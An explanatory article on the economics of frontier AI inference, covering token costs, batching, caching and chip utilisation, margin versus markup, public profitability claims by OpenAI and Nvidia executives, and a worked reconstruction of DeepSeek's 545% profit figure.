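# The economics of frontier AI inference: profit per token, realised margins and the return on computing investment

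## What AI developers sell, what it costs them, and what "profitable" can mean

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell it to businesses and the public, and computing is the largest cost of supplying it. The economics of inference covers what it costs to supply, what developers earn from it, and whether the difference can pay for research, staff and hardware. Executives and investors often describe inference as profitable, but the same company in the same year can show a high margin or a heavy loss, depending on which revenue and costs are included.

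### Tokens, training and inference

A language model processes text in tokens, short chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. It takes in the tokens of a request and then produces its answer one token at a time. Every token, in or out, uses a little time on an expensive chip, so developers publish a list price per million tokens, usually lower for input than for output.

A developer has to train a model before anyone can use it. During training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text and performs tasks well. The developer pays for this before the first sale, and the cost stays the same however many people later use the model, whereas the cost of inference grows with use. Both training and inference need compute, the industry's term for the use of AI chips and the data centres around them, and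 a developer can often switch the same chips between the two.

The split between inference and other uses of compute varies a good deal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that most of the capacity his company was then building was for inference, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9bn, and Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of it went to serving customers. The two statements aren't directly comparable, because Altman spoke of capacity under construction and Anthropic disclosed money already spent. Still, the Anthropic figure means that a developer can earn a good margin on every token it sells while using most of its compute for work that no customer pays for directly.

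### Metered access, subscriptions and free use

Businesses and programmers mostly buy metered access. Their software sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), and the AI developer bills them for each token. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), consumption-based fees from enterprise customers made up about $13.1bn of Anthropic's $16.28bn revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly 80%.

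Individuals more often subscribe to a chat or coding product for a flat monthly fee. Within the developer's usage limits, the fee stays the same however much they use the product, but the cost of serving them rises with use. Someone who asks for a recipe twice a week costs little to serve, while a programmer who keeps the model working all day may use more computing than the fee covers.

Most people who use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, are on the free version (Bergen, 2025, *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*). These users now bring in some money through advertising. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said in August that the advertising business was on track for $1bn a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is about a fiftieth of the roughly $50bn in annualised revenue that the company reported in October.

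For the same model and length of answer, a free token takes as much chip time as one billed by the token. The number of tokens served is therefore fairly useful for estimating cost, but much less useful for estimating income.

### Who buys the chips

Some developers own their hardware. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres. Most others rent from cloud companies, which buy the chips and buildings. Gerut (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nvidia's major cloud customers were nearing $700bn a year in capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on assets that last for years.

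Anthropic rents its compute mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5bn of compute through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Because it rents, its own capex is small. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482m on property and equipment, while its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9bn (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). OpenAI also rents heavily. Close to half of its $34bn of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on leaked audited accounts.

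The same chip appears in the accounts of three companies. Nvidia sells it and records revenue. The cloud company that buys it records capex, then deducts a share of the price from its profits each year as depreciation, over the years it expects the chip to stay useful. The AI developer that rents the chip records the rent as a running cost, and that rent has to cover the cloud company's depreciation, power, buildings and profit. An estimate of the industry's spending that adds the cloud companies' capex to the developers' compute bills therefore counts much of the same hardware twice.

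Two developers could run the same model on the same chips and report quite different figures if one owned the chips and the other rented them. The owner would report a large purchase and, if it kept the chips busy, a lower yearly cost per token than the renter, which would have bought very little. Anthropic has begun an arrangement between the two, leasing chips directly and housing them in data centres that partners run for it. Forlini put the rent on those leases at $125.2bn over five years, before interest.

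### Markup, margin and three kinds of profit

Suppose a batch of tokens costs $2 to produce and sells for $5. The profit is $3. Divided by the cost, that is a markup of 150%. Divided by the revenue, it is a margin of 60%. Either figure converts into the other:

margin = markup ÷ (1 + markup)

The 545% profit figure that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in March 2025 must be a markup, which is profit as a percentage of cost and has no upper limit. A margin is profit as a percentage of revenue, so it cannot exceed 100%.

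At the same meeting with reporters in August 2025, Altman made a calculation of this kind, saying that OpenAI could spend $300bn and sell $400bn in services. Taken at face value, those figures give a markup of 33% and a margin of 25%. But the $300bn was for data centres, which last for years, and Altman gave no period for the $400bn of sales. He also left out the power and the people needed to run the buildings. He was comparing capex with revenue, so neither percentage measures profitability in any one year.

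Accountants calculate a single year's profit in stages, subtracting more costs at each one. Gross profit is revenue less the cost of delivering the product, which for an AI developer is mainly inference compute, plus costs such as customer support and payment fees. Companies differ in which costs they include at this stage. Operating profit is what remains after all other running costs, including research, staff, marketing and depreciation. Net profit is what remains after interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments.

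The last stage, from operating to net result, can outweigh all the earlier ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567m in the third, on revenue of $17.0bn. Its net loss in the third quarter was $23.3bn. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributed the net loss largely to computing costs. That cannot be right, because the operating result already includes those costs, so about $22.7bn of the loss must have come from elsewhere. A likely source is the one Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identified for the net loss of about $80bn in the first half of the year. Anthropic had issued notes whose value rose with its stock, and it had to book the increase as a loss although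 it paid no cash. Net results are therefore almost useless for judging inference at companies financed this way.

### Two public claims

On 14 August 2025 Altman told reporters over dinner in San Francisco, "We're profitable on inference." He added that OpenAI would be a very profitable company without the cost of training. Axios published the remarks. The dinner was on the record, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, attended.

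Lightcap may have been less sure. On Hacker News, twoodfin and 827a discussed a podcast account in which Altman looked to Lightcap for confirmation and Lightcap replied, "we're pretty close". This is weak evidence because it is a forum user's transcript of somebody else's recollection. But the discussion did raise a real ambiguity about what "profitable" means. Revenue from inference can comfortably exceed the cost of the chips while the company, even excluding training, still loses money after paying for staff, marketing and offices.

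Altman was open about leaving out training, but he also said that OpenAI would always be training the next model, so an OpenAI without training costs is hypothetical. He did not say whether his calculation included the cost of serving free users. This matters because one of OpenAI's internal measures, the compute margin, counts only the cost of serving paying users. He also did not mention salaries or the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft.

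In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, later estimated the missing items. They estimated that from August to December 2025, a period that includes the dinner, OpenAI earned about $6bn and spent about $4bn on inference for paying and free users, a gross margin of around 30%. Subtracting roughly $1bn for the staff who run and support the models, $0.5bn for sales and marketing and $0.2bn for administration left almost nothing. Their central estimate of the operating margin before research was minus 5%, with a 90% range from minus 30% to plus 10%, and it excluded Microsoft's share, reportedly about 20% of revenue. The inputs come from press reports and acknowledged guesses, such as the assumption that 40% of employees' stock awards should be counted as a cost of running models rather than developing them.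 On these figures, Altman's claim holds if "profitable" means gross profit. If it means operating profit before research, the claim is slightly more likely to be false than true.

In another interview, covered by Search Engine Journal, Altman made the softer claim that OpenAI would be profitable much earlier if it were not increasing its training spending so aggressively. With all costs included, the company had an operating loss of $20.92bn on revenue of $13.07bn in 2025, according to leaked accounts cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Landymore reported an operating loss of $10.9bn in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1bn in the previous quarter, even though revenue had grown by around 50%. These losses include the training spending that Altman had set aside, so they show how large it is but do not refute his claim about inference.

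The other claim comes from a supplier. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of AI in the quarterly results that NVIDIA (2026) published on 26 August, "Its tokens are productive and profitable." He added that compute is now revenue. He had argued much the same in February, when analysts asked whether the cloud companies could keep up their spending. Compute is literally revenue for Nvidia, because it sells the chips that others use, and its gross margin was 75% in the quarter reported in August. But Huang did not say whose profit he meant. A developer profits from compute only if it keeps the chips busy with work that somebody pays for, at a price above the cost. Chips that serve free users earn little, and chips used for research earn nothing until a later model sells. Nvidia profits from its chips even if the buyer loses money on the tokens, as long as the buyer keeps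 ordering.

### An invented company

Real accounts rarely give every figure at once, so a made-up developer makes it easier to see how the measures differ. These are its figures for one year.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value at list price of all tokens served, free ones included | $10.0bn |
| Cost of running the models to serve those tokens | $3.0bn |
| Revenue collected | $5.0bn |
| Free users' share of the tokens | 30% |
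| Support, payment and partner fees | $0.5bn |
| Research compute | $2.0bn |
| Other research and staff | $1.0bn |
| Purchase price of its chips and buildings | $15bn |

The company owns its hardware. The $15bn is capex on assets that last several years, so it is not a cost of this one year. The $3.0bn and the $2.0bn already include the year's depreciation on those assets, so adding it separately would count it twice.

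The most favourable calculation uses only the top two rows. Tokens worth $10.0bn at list price cost $3.0bn to serve, which leaves $7.0bn, a margin of 70%. This shows that list prices are well above the cost of serving the tokens. A developer with a negative margin here would lose money even if every user paid list price. But the 70% is theoretical, because the company never collected $10.0bn. The margin changes when the calculation uses the money the company did collect, and changes again as each further cost is included.

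## Working out what a token costs to produce

The invented company's 70% margin depends on the list price of its tokens and the $3.0bn it spent on serving them. List prices are public, but developers rarely publish their serving costs, so outsiders have to estimate them from the price of a chip and the number of tokens it produces.

### Chip price divided by output

The estimate uses one formula:

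cost per million tokens = hourly chip price × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of the chip's attainable output that is used over the period. If a chip costs $3 an hour and can produce 1,000 tokens a second, it produces 3.6 million tokens in an hour at full utilisation, which works out to $0.83 per million. At half utilisation it produces 1.8 million tokens for the same $3, so the cost doubles to $1.67 per million.

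The best public source for real speeds is InferenceX, a benchmark run by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. (It was called InferenceMAX until *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) introduced the new name.) The firm runs open models, which anyone can download, on many kinds of chip and measures the output. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives results up to August 2026 for a large Chinese open model on a recent Nvidia chip. With each user receiving 50 tokens a second, one chip handled 1,599 tokens a second, counting both input and output. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At $1.73 an hour and full use, the formula gives $0.30 per million tokens.

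That $1.73 is an estimate of what a very large cloud company pays to own and run the chip, including depreciation. Renters pay more, with the same source putting the retail rent at $2.60. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which averages prices across the rental market, lists the B200 at $3.68. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an implied price of $9.52 on 28 November.

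| Hourly price of a B200 | Cost per million tokens, full use | Cost per million tokens, half use |
|---|---|---|
| $1.73 (owner's cost) | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| $2.60 (retail rent) | $0.45 | $0.90 |
| $3.68 (rental index) | $0.64 | $1.28 |
| $9.52 (implied price, November 2026) | $1.65 | $3.31 |

The choice of hourly price alone changes the estimated cost of a token more than fivefold. The $9.52 figure deserves the least weight because it is an implied price, which is weaker evidence than a record of what renters paid. Advertised prices can also mislead. For the H100, an older Nvidia chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised rate of $3.53 in the same month. But the newest chips have clearly become more expensive to rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that their median posted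 price rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026.

Big developers may pay less than any of these rents. According to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), Microsoft reportedly supplies OpenAI with compute at below-market rates. An estimate based on market rents could therefore overstate what OpenAI pays for compute.

### Why writing costs more than reading

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. To process text, the chip fetches the weights from its memory and does arithmetic with them. A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. Fetching the weights takes the same time however many tokens the pass handles.

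The model first processes the prompt, in a stage called prefill. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in one pass and use each weight it fetches thousands of times. Epoch AI explains that prefill also fills the "KV cache", a store of intermediate results that the model uses to avoid reprocessing earlier text.

Then the model writes its answer, a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the model writes them in sequence, with a new pass for each step. Every pass fetches the weights again and reads the growing KV cache, so the arithmetic circuits spend most of this time waiting for data.

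Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimated how much more it costs to write tokens than to read them, assuming an H100 at $2 an hour. With the arithmetic circuits fully busy, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, would cost about $0.11 per million tokens. But at a practical speed, the circuits are only about 17% busy during writing. They should be at least 50% busy during reading, which makes an input token about a third as expensive as an output token. Across practical speeds, Erdil found that the circuits are three to five times less busy during writing than during reading. This percentage is separate from the utilisation in the cost formula. A measured speed, such as 1,599 tokens a second, already reflects the time the circuits spend waiting, so deducting that time again would count it twice.

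List prices show a similar gap. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the financial-data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) reported that Anthropic charged five times as much for output as for input on Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI six times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol. Rolfes attributed the gap to physics rather than pricing strategy. Physics explains most of it, but OpenAI's ratio is slightly above Erdil's range, so pricing strategy may explain some of the gap.

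### Sharing one read of the weights

An operator can reduce the waiting by serving many users in the same pass, which is called batching. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them to generate one token for each user in the batch.

Erdil's simplest case is a model that runs on one chip, with short prompts. Let *N* be the number of weights, *p* the bytes each one occupies, *B* the bytes the chip can fetch per second, *C* the arithmetic operations it can do per second, and *b* the number of requests in the batch. Then:

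chip-seconds per token = the larger of p·N ÷ (b·B) and 2·N ÷ C

The first term is the time spent fetching weights, split among *b* users. The second is the time spent on arithmetic, which takes two operations per weight for every token, however many users there are. Each extra user lowers the cost per token until the two terms are equal, at *b* = p·C ÷ (2·B).

An H100 can fetch about 3.3 trillion bytes and do about 1,000 trillion operations a second. At two bytes per weight, the best batch is therefore about 300 requests. A model with 8 billion weights occupies 16 gigabytes, so fetching the weights once takes 4.8 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets about 206 tokens a second, at a cost of $2.69 per million tokens if the H100 costs $2 an hour. With 32 users, the cost falls to about 8 cents per million tokens. With 300, it falls to just under 1 cent, and each user still gets the same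 speed. Adding more users beyond that point slows everyone's output without lowering the cost per token.

Savings are smaller in practice. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on Nvidia A800 chips in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. The cost would have fallen by a factor of 6 if fetching weights had been the only expense.

Part of the reason is that users share the weights but not the KV cache. Erdil calculated the effect for Mistral Large 2, an open model with 244 gigabytes of weights. Its cache grows by about 360 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 36 gigabytes. Once a batch contains more than about seven such conversations, the chips spend more time fetching caches than weights. Reading the cache alone then costs about $6.06 per million output tokens, however large the batch. DeepSeek-V3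 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which cuts this cost to roughly a sixth. Two models with the same number of weights can therefore have very different serving costs for long documents.

### Paying for speed

In the simplest case, a batch of 300 slows nobody down, but in practice users' speed falls at much smaller batch sizes, because every added request brings more cache to read and more data for the chips to exchange. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) compares a large batch to a bus, which is cheap per passenger but slow, and a small one to a race car. In one configuration it describes, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200, so each token took about thirty times as much chip time.

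An operator can also generate tokens faster by splitting the model across more chips, so that each has fewer weights to fetch. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and each exchange adds a delay. Erdil found that for short prompts these delays limit speed more than memory does. For DeepSeek-V3, a good compromise between speed and cost was 54 H100s serving 247 requests at once, at 116 tokens a second per user and $1.10 per million tokens. The model's maximum speed, regardless of cost, was 215 tokens a second per user.

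Speculative decoding partly avoids the trade-off. A small, cheap model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that fit its own predictions. Erdil estimated that if the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, users can get their tokens up to about twice as fast for the same money.

Measured costs also rise steeply with speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on the B200, SemiAnalysis reports $0.18 per million tokens at 75 tokens a second per user and $2.31 at 200, about thirteen times as much. It also reports a higher cost, $0.30, at the slower speed of 50 tokens a second, but that result came from different software and may have been counted differently. According to a note in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, some results divide the cost by only the reading chips or only the writing chips. Small gaps between results may therefore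 mean little, but the thirteenfold gap is between two results from the same software.

Newer hardware changes the speed at which tokens become expensive to produce. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* covers a system that links 72 chips in one rack. In a test with coding agents, a million tokens cost $0.008 at 100 tokens a second per user and $0.17 at 200.

Some developers now charge more for "fast modes". An outsider who calculates the margin using a fast-mode price and the cost of slow service will greatly overestimate it.

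### What caching saves

Operators can keep a conversation's KV cache after the model has answered. When the next request begins with the same text, the model loads the stored results and processes only the new text. This matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor, because each step sends the whole history again.

SemiAnalysis built a version of its benchmark, AgentX, from the traffic of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AgentX v1.0 methodology* gives an illustrative request in which 234,900 tokens came from the cache, the model newly read 1,600, and it wrote 390. Without the cache, the model would have had to read almost 150 times as much. Such heavy use of the cache is typical of coding agents, and *AgentX Methodology* gives a cache-hit rate of 99% for its full collection of sessions. But the cache takes up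 scarce memory, and if the user pauses long enough for the operator to delete it, the model has to read everything again.

Caching makes cost per million tokens an ambiguous measure. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives a cost of $0.009 per million tokens on agent traffic at 50 tokens a second. That is about a thirty-fourth of the $0.30 for the same model on the B200, which is only a slightly different chip. Most of the gap comes from which tokens the benchmark counts. The median agent request had 142,016 input tokens, nearly all cached, and 444 output tokens, or about 320 tokens handled for each one written, compared with nine in the chat test.

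If the whole cost is assigned to output tokens, the agent test costs about $2.80 per million and the chat test about $2.70. The first figure is rough because it relies on medians, but the huge gap between the tests almost disappears. A cost per million tokens is therefore of little use unless the reader knows whether it counts input, cached input or output, and it should be compared only with a list price for the same type of token.

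### Idle chips

The $0.30 and $0.009 figures both assume full use. For AgentX, SemiAnalysis fills the caches in advance and then measures one hour in which a fixed number of agents send each request after the steps before it are complete. Demand on a real service is less regular because many customers work at the same time of day. A developer that turned them away at the busiest hour would lose them to a competitor, so it has to pay for enough chips to cover the peak, plus some spare for breakdowns and sudden surges.

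Suppose demand takes up 80% of a developer's capacity for eight hours, 50% for the next eight and 20% overnight. Average utilisation is 50%, so the cost doubles from $0.30 to $0.60, even though the chips run as fast as in the benchmark whenever they have work.

A developer can fill some of the quiet hours by selling delayed processing at a discount or by giving the idle chips to its researchers. Using the chips for research is efficient, but it moves part of the cost of covering the peak from inference to research, which makes the margin on inference look better. A company that only hosts other people's models has no research to run on its idle chips. Few developers disclose their utilisation, which makes it one of the weakest inputs in any outside estimate. DeepSeek is the main exception, since its March 2025 figures come from a full day of real traffic.

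### Cheaper tokens and dearer tasks

The cost of producing a token has been falling quickly. At 54 tokens a second per user, DeepSeek's R1 model cost $0.59 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.082 on the newer GB200, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*. Better software also lowers the cost. Many of the results in SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, from autumn 2026, were 40% to 80% cheaper than results on the same hardware one or two months earlier.

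But customers want finished tasks, and tasks now take more tokens. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and the operator must produce each of those tokens at the output rate. An agent plans, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again, dozens or hundreds of times. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that such work now dominates the traffic that AI services handle.

The AgentX collection contains 8,271 sessions with 3.41 million requests and 613 billion tokens, an average of about 410 requests and 74 million tokens per session. At the B300's $0.009 per million tokens, an average session would cost about 65 cents to serve. That is roughly 240 times the cost of one request in the B200 chat test, which is about a quarter of a cent, even though each token in the session costs 1/34 as much. The ratio is more useful than the 65 cents because the sessions ran on Anthropic's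 models, whose costs nobody outside the company knows.

Failed attempts add to the bill. Rolfes calculates the buyer's cost like this:

cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected number of attempts

A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. For a task with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 per attempt and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 about $0.13. With success rates of 90% and 75%, that comes to $0.67 and $0.17 per completed task. Rolfes then adds $17 of staff time for each failure, which makes Opus the cheaper model, at $2.56 per completed task compared with $5.83 for Muse Spark. This result depends on the success rates and the $17, which Rolfes assumed rather than measured. Still, the cost of failures explains why buyers may keep paying a high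 price per token when cheaper models are available.

For the developer, a retry brings in more revenue on metered access but only adds cost on a flat subscription.

### An outside estimate and its assumptions

In August 2025 the blogger Martin Alderson estimated that leading developers had gross margins of 80% to 95% on metered access, counting only the cost of compute. Alderson knew the economics of large cloud services but had never run frontier models at scale, and he presented the estimate as a rough calculation.

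The estimate starts with 72 H100s rented at $2 an hour each, or $144 an hour in total. They are split into nine groups of eight, and each group serves 32 requests at a time. Nobody outside the developers knows how large their models are, so the estimate uses DeepSeek R1 instead. That model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which take up 74 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 can read that much from memory about 45 times a second, so each group produces 45 × 32 = 1,440 tokens a second. The nine groups together produce 46.7 million tokens an hour, which puts the output cost at $3.08 per million. The same method, with 1,000-token prompts, gave an input cost of $0.003 per million. Alderson compared these costs with list prices of $15 per million for output and $3 for input.

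Alderson's input figure is physically impossible. In the Hacker News discussion *Are OpenAI and Anthropic losing money on inference?*, the user chillee pointed out that it would require about seven times the H100's maximum arithmetic speed. Alderson had assumed that input processing is limited by how fast the chip fetches data, but it is limited by arithmetic. At half the chip's maximum arithmetic speed, input costs about 8 cents per million tokens. That is 27 times the original figure but less than 3% of the $3 price, so the correction barely changes the margin.

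The output figure contains two errors that nearly cancel. Alderson gave each group of eight chips the memory speed of one, which makes the cost up to eight times too high. The estimate also assumes that a batch fetches only 74 gigabytes, which makes the cost too low. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only a few of its many specialised blocks, but different users' tokens need different blocks. By Erdil's formula, a batch of 32 requests would use about 64% of the blocks, or some 430 gigabytes even at one byte per weight. Correcting both errors gives an output cost of about $2.25, compared with the original $3.08.

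Other assumptions matter more. The table changes them one at a time, starting from $3.08 and comparing the result with the $15 output price.

| Change to the estimate | Output cost per million tokens | Margin at $15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.08 | 79% |
| 256 requests per group instead of 32 | $0.39 | 97% |
| Chip price of $2.74 an hour instead of $2 | $4.22 | 72% |
| Chips busy half the time | $6.16 | 59% |
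| Twice as many weights in use per token | $6.16 | 59% |
| The last three changes together | $16.88 | −13% |

The 256-request row is a best case, because a larger batch also uses more of the model's blocks. No single change removes the margin, but three unfavourable ones together do. All three are plausible, though larger batches could easily offset them.

Model size is the hardest of these to settle. The software engineer Goedecke also had to guess it in a similar estimate. It can have a large effect on cost. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* puts Kimi K3, another big Chinese open model, at $0.10 per million tokens on the B300, about eleven times the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same chip, at the same speed and on the same test.

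Later estimates also found large margins. Rolfes put the cost of serving a frontier model at $6 to $8 per million output tokens, a margin of about 70% at Opus's price of $25. Rolfes's further conclusion that much cheaper models sell at a loss is doubtful, because it applies the same $7 midpoint to models that are probably smaller and cheaper to serve. In a later post, Alderson estimated that usage worth $5,000 a month at Anthropic's list prices costs the company perhaps $500 to serve, a margin of 90%.

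These estimates make it likely that list prices are well above the cost of compute, at least for the most expensive models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because they all depend on guesses about the same undisclosed models. They also treat the list price as income, but a developer collects that price on only some of the tokens it serves.

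## From list-price revenue to money collected: DeepSeek's 545% figure

On 1 March 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a day's traffic for its two main models, the cost of serving that traffic, and the revenue it would have earned at list price. The implied profit was 545% of cost. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower". It gave enough detail for outsiders to check the 545% figure and work out how far revenue could fall before the service lost money.

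### Rebuilding the figure

The numbers come from DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a post on the code-sharing site GitHub that covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. In that period V3, a general chat model, and R1, a reasoning model, together processed 608bn input tokens, of which 342bn (56.3%) came from the cache, and generated 168bn output tokens. These totals cover all use of the website, the app and the API.

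DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, or nodes, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, a less powerful version of the H100 made for China. It valued each chip at $2 an hour:

226.75 nodes × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

For the revenue, it priced every token as if R1 had handled it.

| Type of token | Tokens | R1 price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342bn | $0.14 | $47,880 |
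| New input | 266bn | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168bn | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776bn | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and the $73 difference comes from rounding the token counts. Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, which is 545% of the cost and 84.5% of the revenue. The 545% is therefore a markup, although DeepSeek called it a "cost profit margin".

The post also gives average speeds, which we can use to split the cost between reading and writing. A node handled about 73,700 input tokens a second when reading, including cached ones, or 14,800 output tokens a second when writing. At those speeds, the day's input would occupy about 95 nodes around the clock and the output about 131. The total is about 227 nodes, almost exactly the average DeepSeek reported. Writing therefore cost about $0.30 per million output tokens and reading about $0.06 per million input tokens.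 The figures are consistent with one another, but this doesn't independently confirm them, because DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the same totals.

### Is the low cost believable?

Martin Alderson's outside estimate assumed that eight H100s running R1 would generate 1,440 tokens a second. DeepSeek reported about ten times as many from eight weaker chips. Batch size explains most of the difference.

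Each layer of V3 and R1 contains 256 specialised blocks, called experts, and each token uses only 8 of them. An expert therefore handles one in 32 tokens on average, so in a batch of 320 requests, each fetch of an expert's weights serves only about ten tokens. DeepSeek raised that number by pooling requests over many more chips. To generate output, it ran very large batches across a group of 144 chips in 18 nodes, with two experts on each chip. This gave it 288 places for 256 experts, and it filled the other 32 with duplicates to help spread the load when some experts were busier than others. Chips in such a large group have to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek hid much of the delay by splitting each batch in two, so that the chips could work on one half while the other half's data was in transit.

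Slow service also helped keep DeepSeek's cost per token low. Each user received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, less than half the slowest speed in the SemiAnalysis tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A competitor that promised much faster answers on the same chips could not generate tokens for $0.30 per million.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) provides some outside support for these speeds. It describes a test on 12 nodes of H100s with freely available software, in which each node read 52,300 tokens a second or wrote 22,300, for a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens. The test used prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's models had an average of 4,989 tokens of context in the KV cache for each token they wrote, and longer context slows writing. Still, a team outside the company reached similar efficiency within about two months, so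 the cost per token is credible, though nobody outside DeepSeek has confirmed the traffic.

### What the $87,072 leaves out

DeepSeek counted only the cost of the chips that were serving users, and left out training V3 and R1, the research behind them, and its staff. At the February rate of $87,072 a day, serving would cost about $32m a year. According to 凤凰网's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), which relays leaked figures, DeepSeek spent about 1.2bn yuan, or roughly $180m, on renting and buying computing equipment in 2025. The $32m is less than a fifth of that, though the comparison is rough because some of the money went on chips that will last for years.

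DeepSeek also based its cost on average rather than peak use, because at night it moved idle nodes to research and training. Paying around the clock for the peak of 278 nodes would raise the daily cost to $106,752 and lower the margin to 81%.

The $2 an hour was also an assumption. DeepSeek may have owned some or all of its chips, and owning can cost much less per hour than renting. For the newer B200, owning cost about two-thirds as much as renting at retail prices. At the same ratio, DeepSeek's daily cost would fall to about $58,000 and its margin would rise to 90%. At $3 an hour, the cost would be $130,608 and the margin 77%.

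The owner's cost of the chips is the better guide to the profit DeepSeek would report, while the market rent is better for deciding whether serving users is a good use of the chips, because it is roughly what someone else would pay to use them. On either measure, the cost would have to be several times higher to eliminate a margin of 84.5%, so the main weakness of the 545% figure is its revenue estimate.

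### Undoing the assumptions about revenue

The realisation rate is the revenue a developer collects divided by what all the tokens it served would have earned at list price. DeepSeek gave three reasons why its rate was below 100%: V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and API customers paid less at night. Its prices and discounts were public, but it did not publish how much of the traffic was free, went to V3 or came at night, so anyone reconstructing the rate has to assume those shares.

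DeepSeek then charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3, about half of R1's $2.19, so the illustration below uses half of R1's price for every type of token. On 26 February, DeepSeek had announced a night discount of 50% for V3 and 75% for R1, from 00:30 to 08:30 Beijing time. The illustration prices all tokens as V3, so it applies the 50% discount, and it assumes that a quarter of the tokens fell in those hours. The cost is $87,072 in every row because the chips do the same work in each case.

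| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Daily revenue | Realisation rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens at R1 prices | $562,027 | 100% | 84.5% |
| All tokens at V3 prices | $281,000 | 50% | 69% |
| Half price for a quarter of tokens | $246,000 | 44% | 65% |
| Half of all tokens free | $123,000 | 22% | 29% |
| Three-quarters of all tokens free | $61,500 | 11% | −42% |

The V3 row understates revenue, because some of the traffic went to R1, which was priced higher. Even with V3's lower prices and the night discounts, the margin is comfortable. Whether DeepSeek made a profit or a loss depends on how much of the use was free, and that assumption has the least evidence.

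The night discount may cost DeepSeek less than it seems to. A chart from the post, reproduced by The Decoder, shows a nearly constant cost through the day while theoretical revenue rises and falls. When a customer moves work to a quiet hour, DeepSeek earns money from chips it would otherwise have used less fully. Some of that work might never have come in at full price.

### The break-even realisation rate

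The service breaks even when the revenue it collects equals its cost. Dividing both by the list-price revenue gives:

break-even realisation rate = cost ÷ list-price revenue

For DeepSeek this is $87,072 ÷ $562,027, or 15.5%. If it collected less than 15.5 cents for every dollar of tokens at list price, it lost money on inference alone, before paying for any research. The margin at any other rate follows directly:

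margin = 1 − break-even rate ÷ realisation rate

With the V3 prices and night discounts in the table, DeepSeek would need to charge for at least 35% of its tokens.

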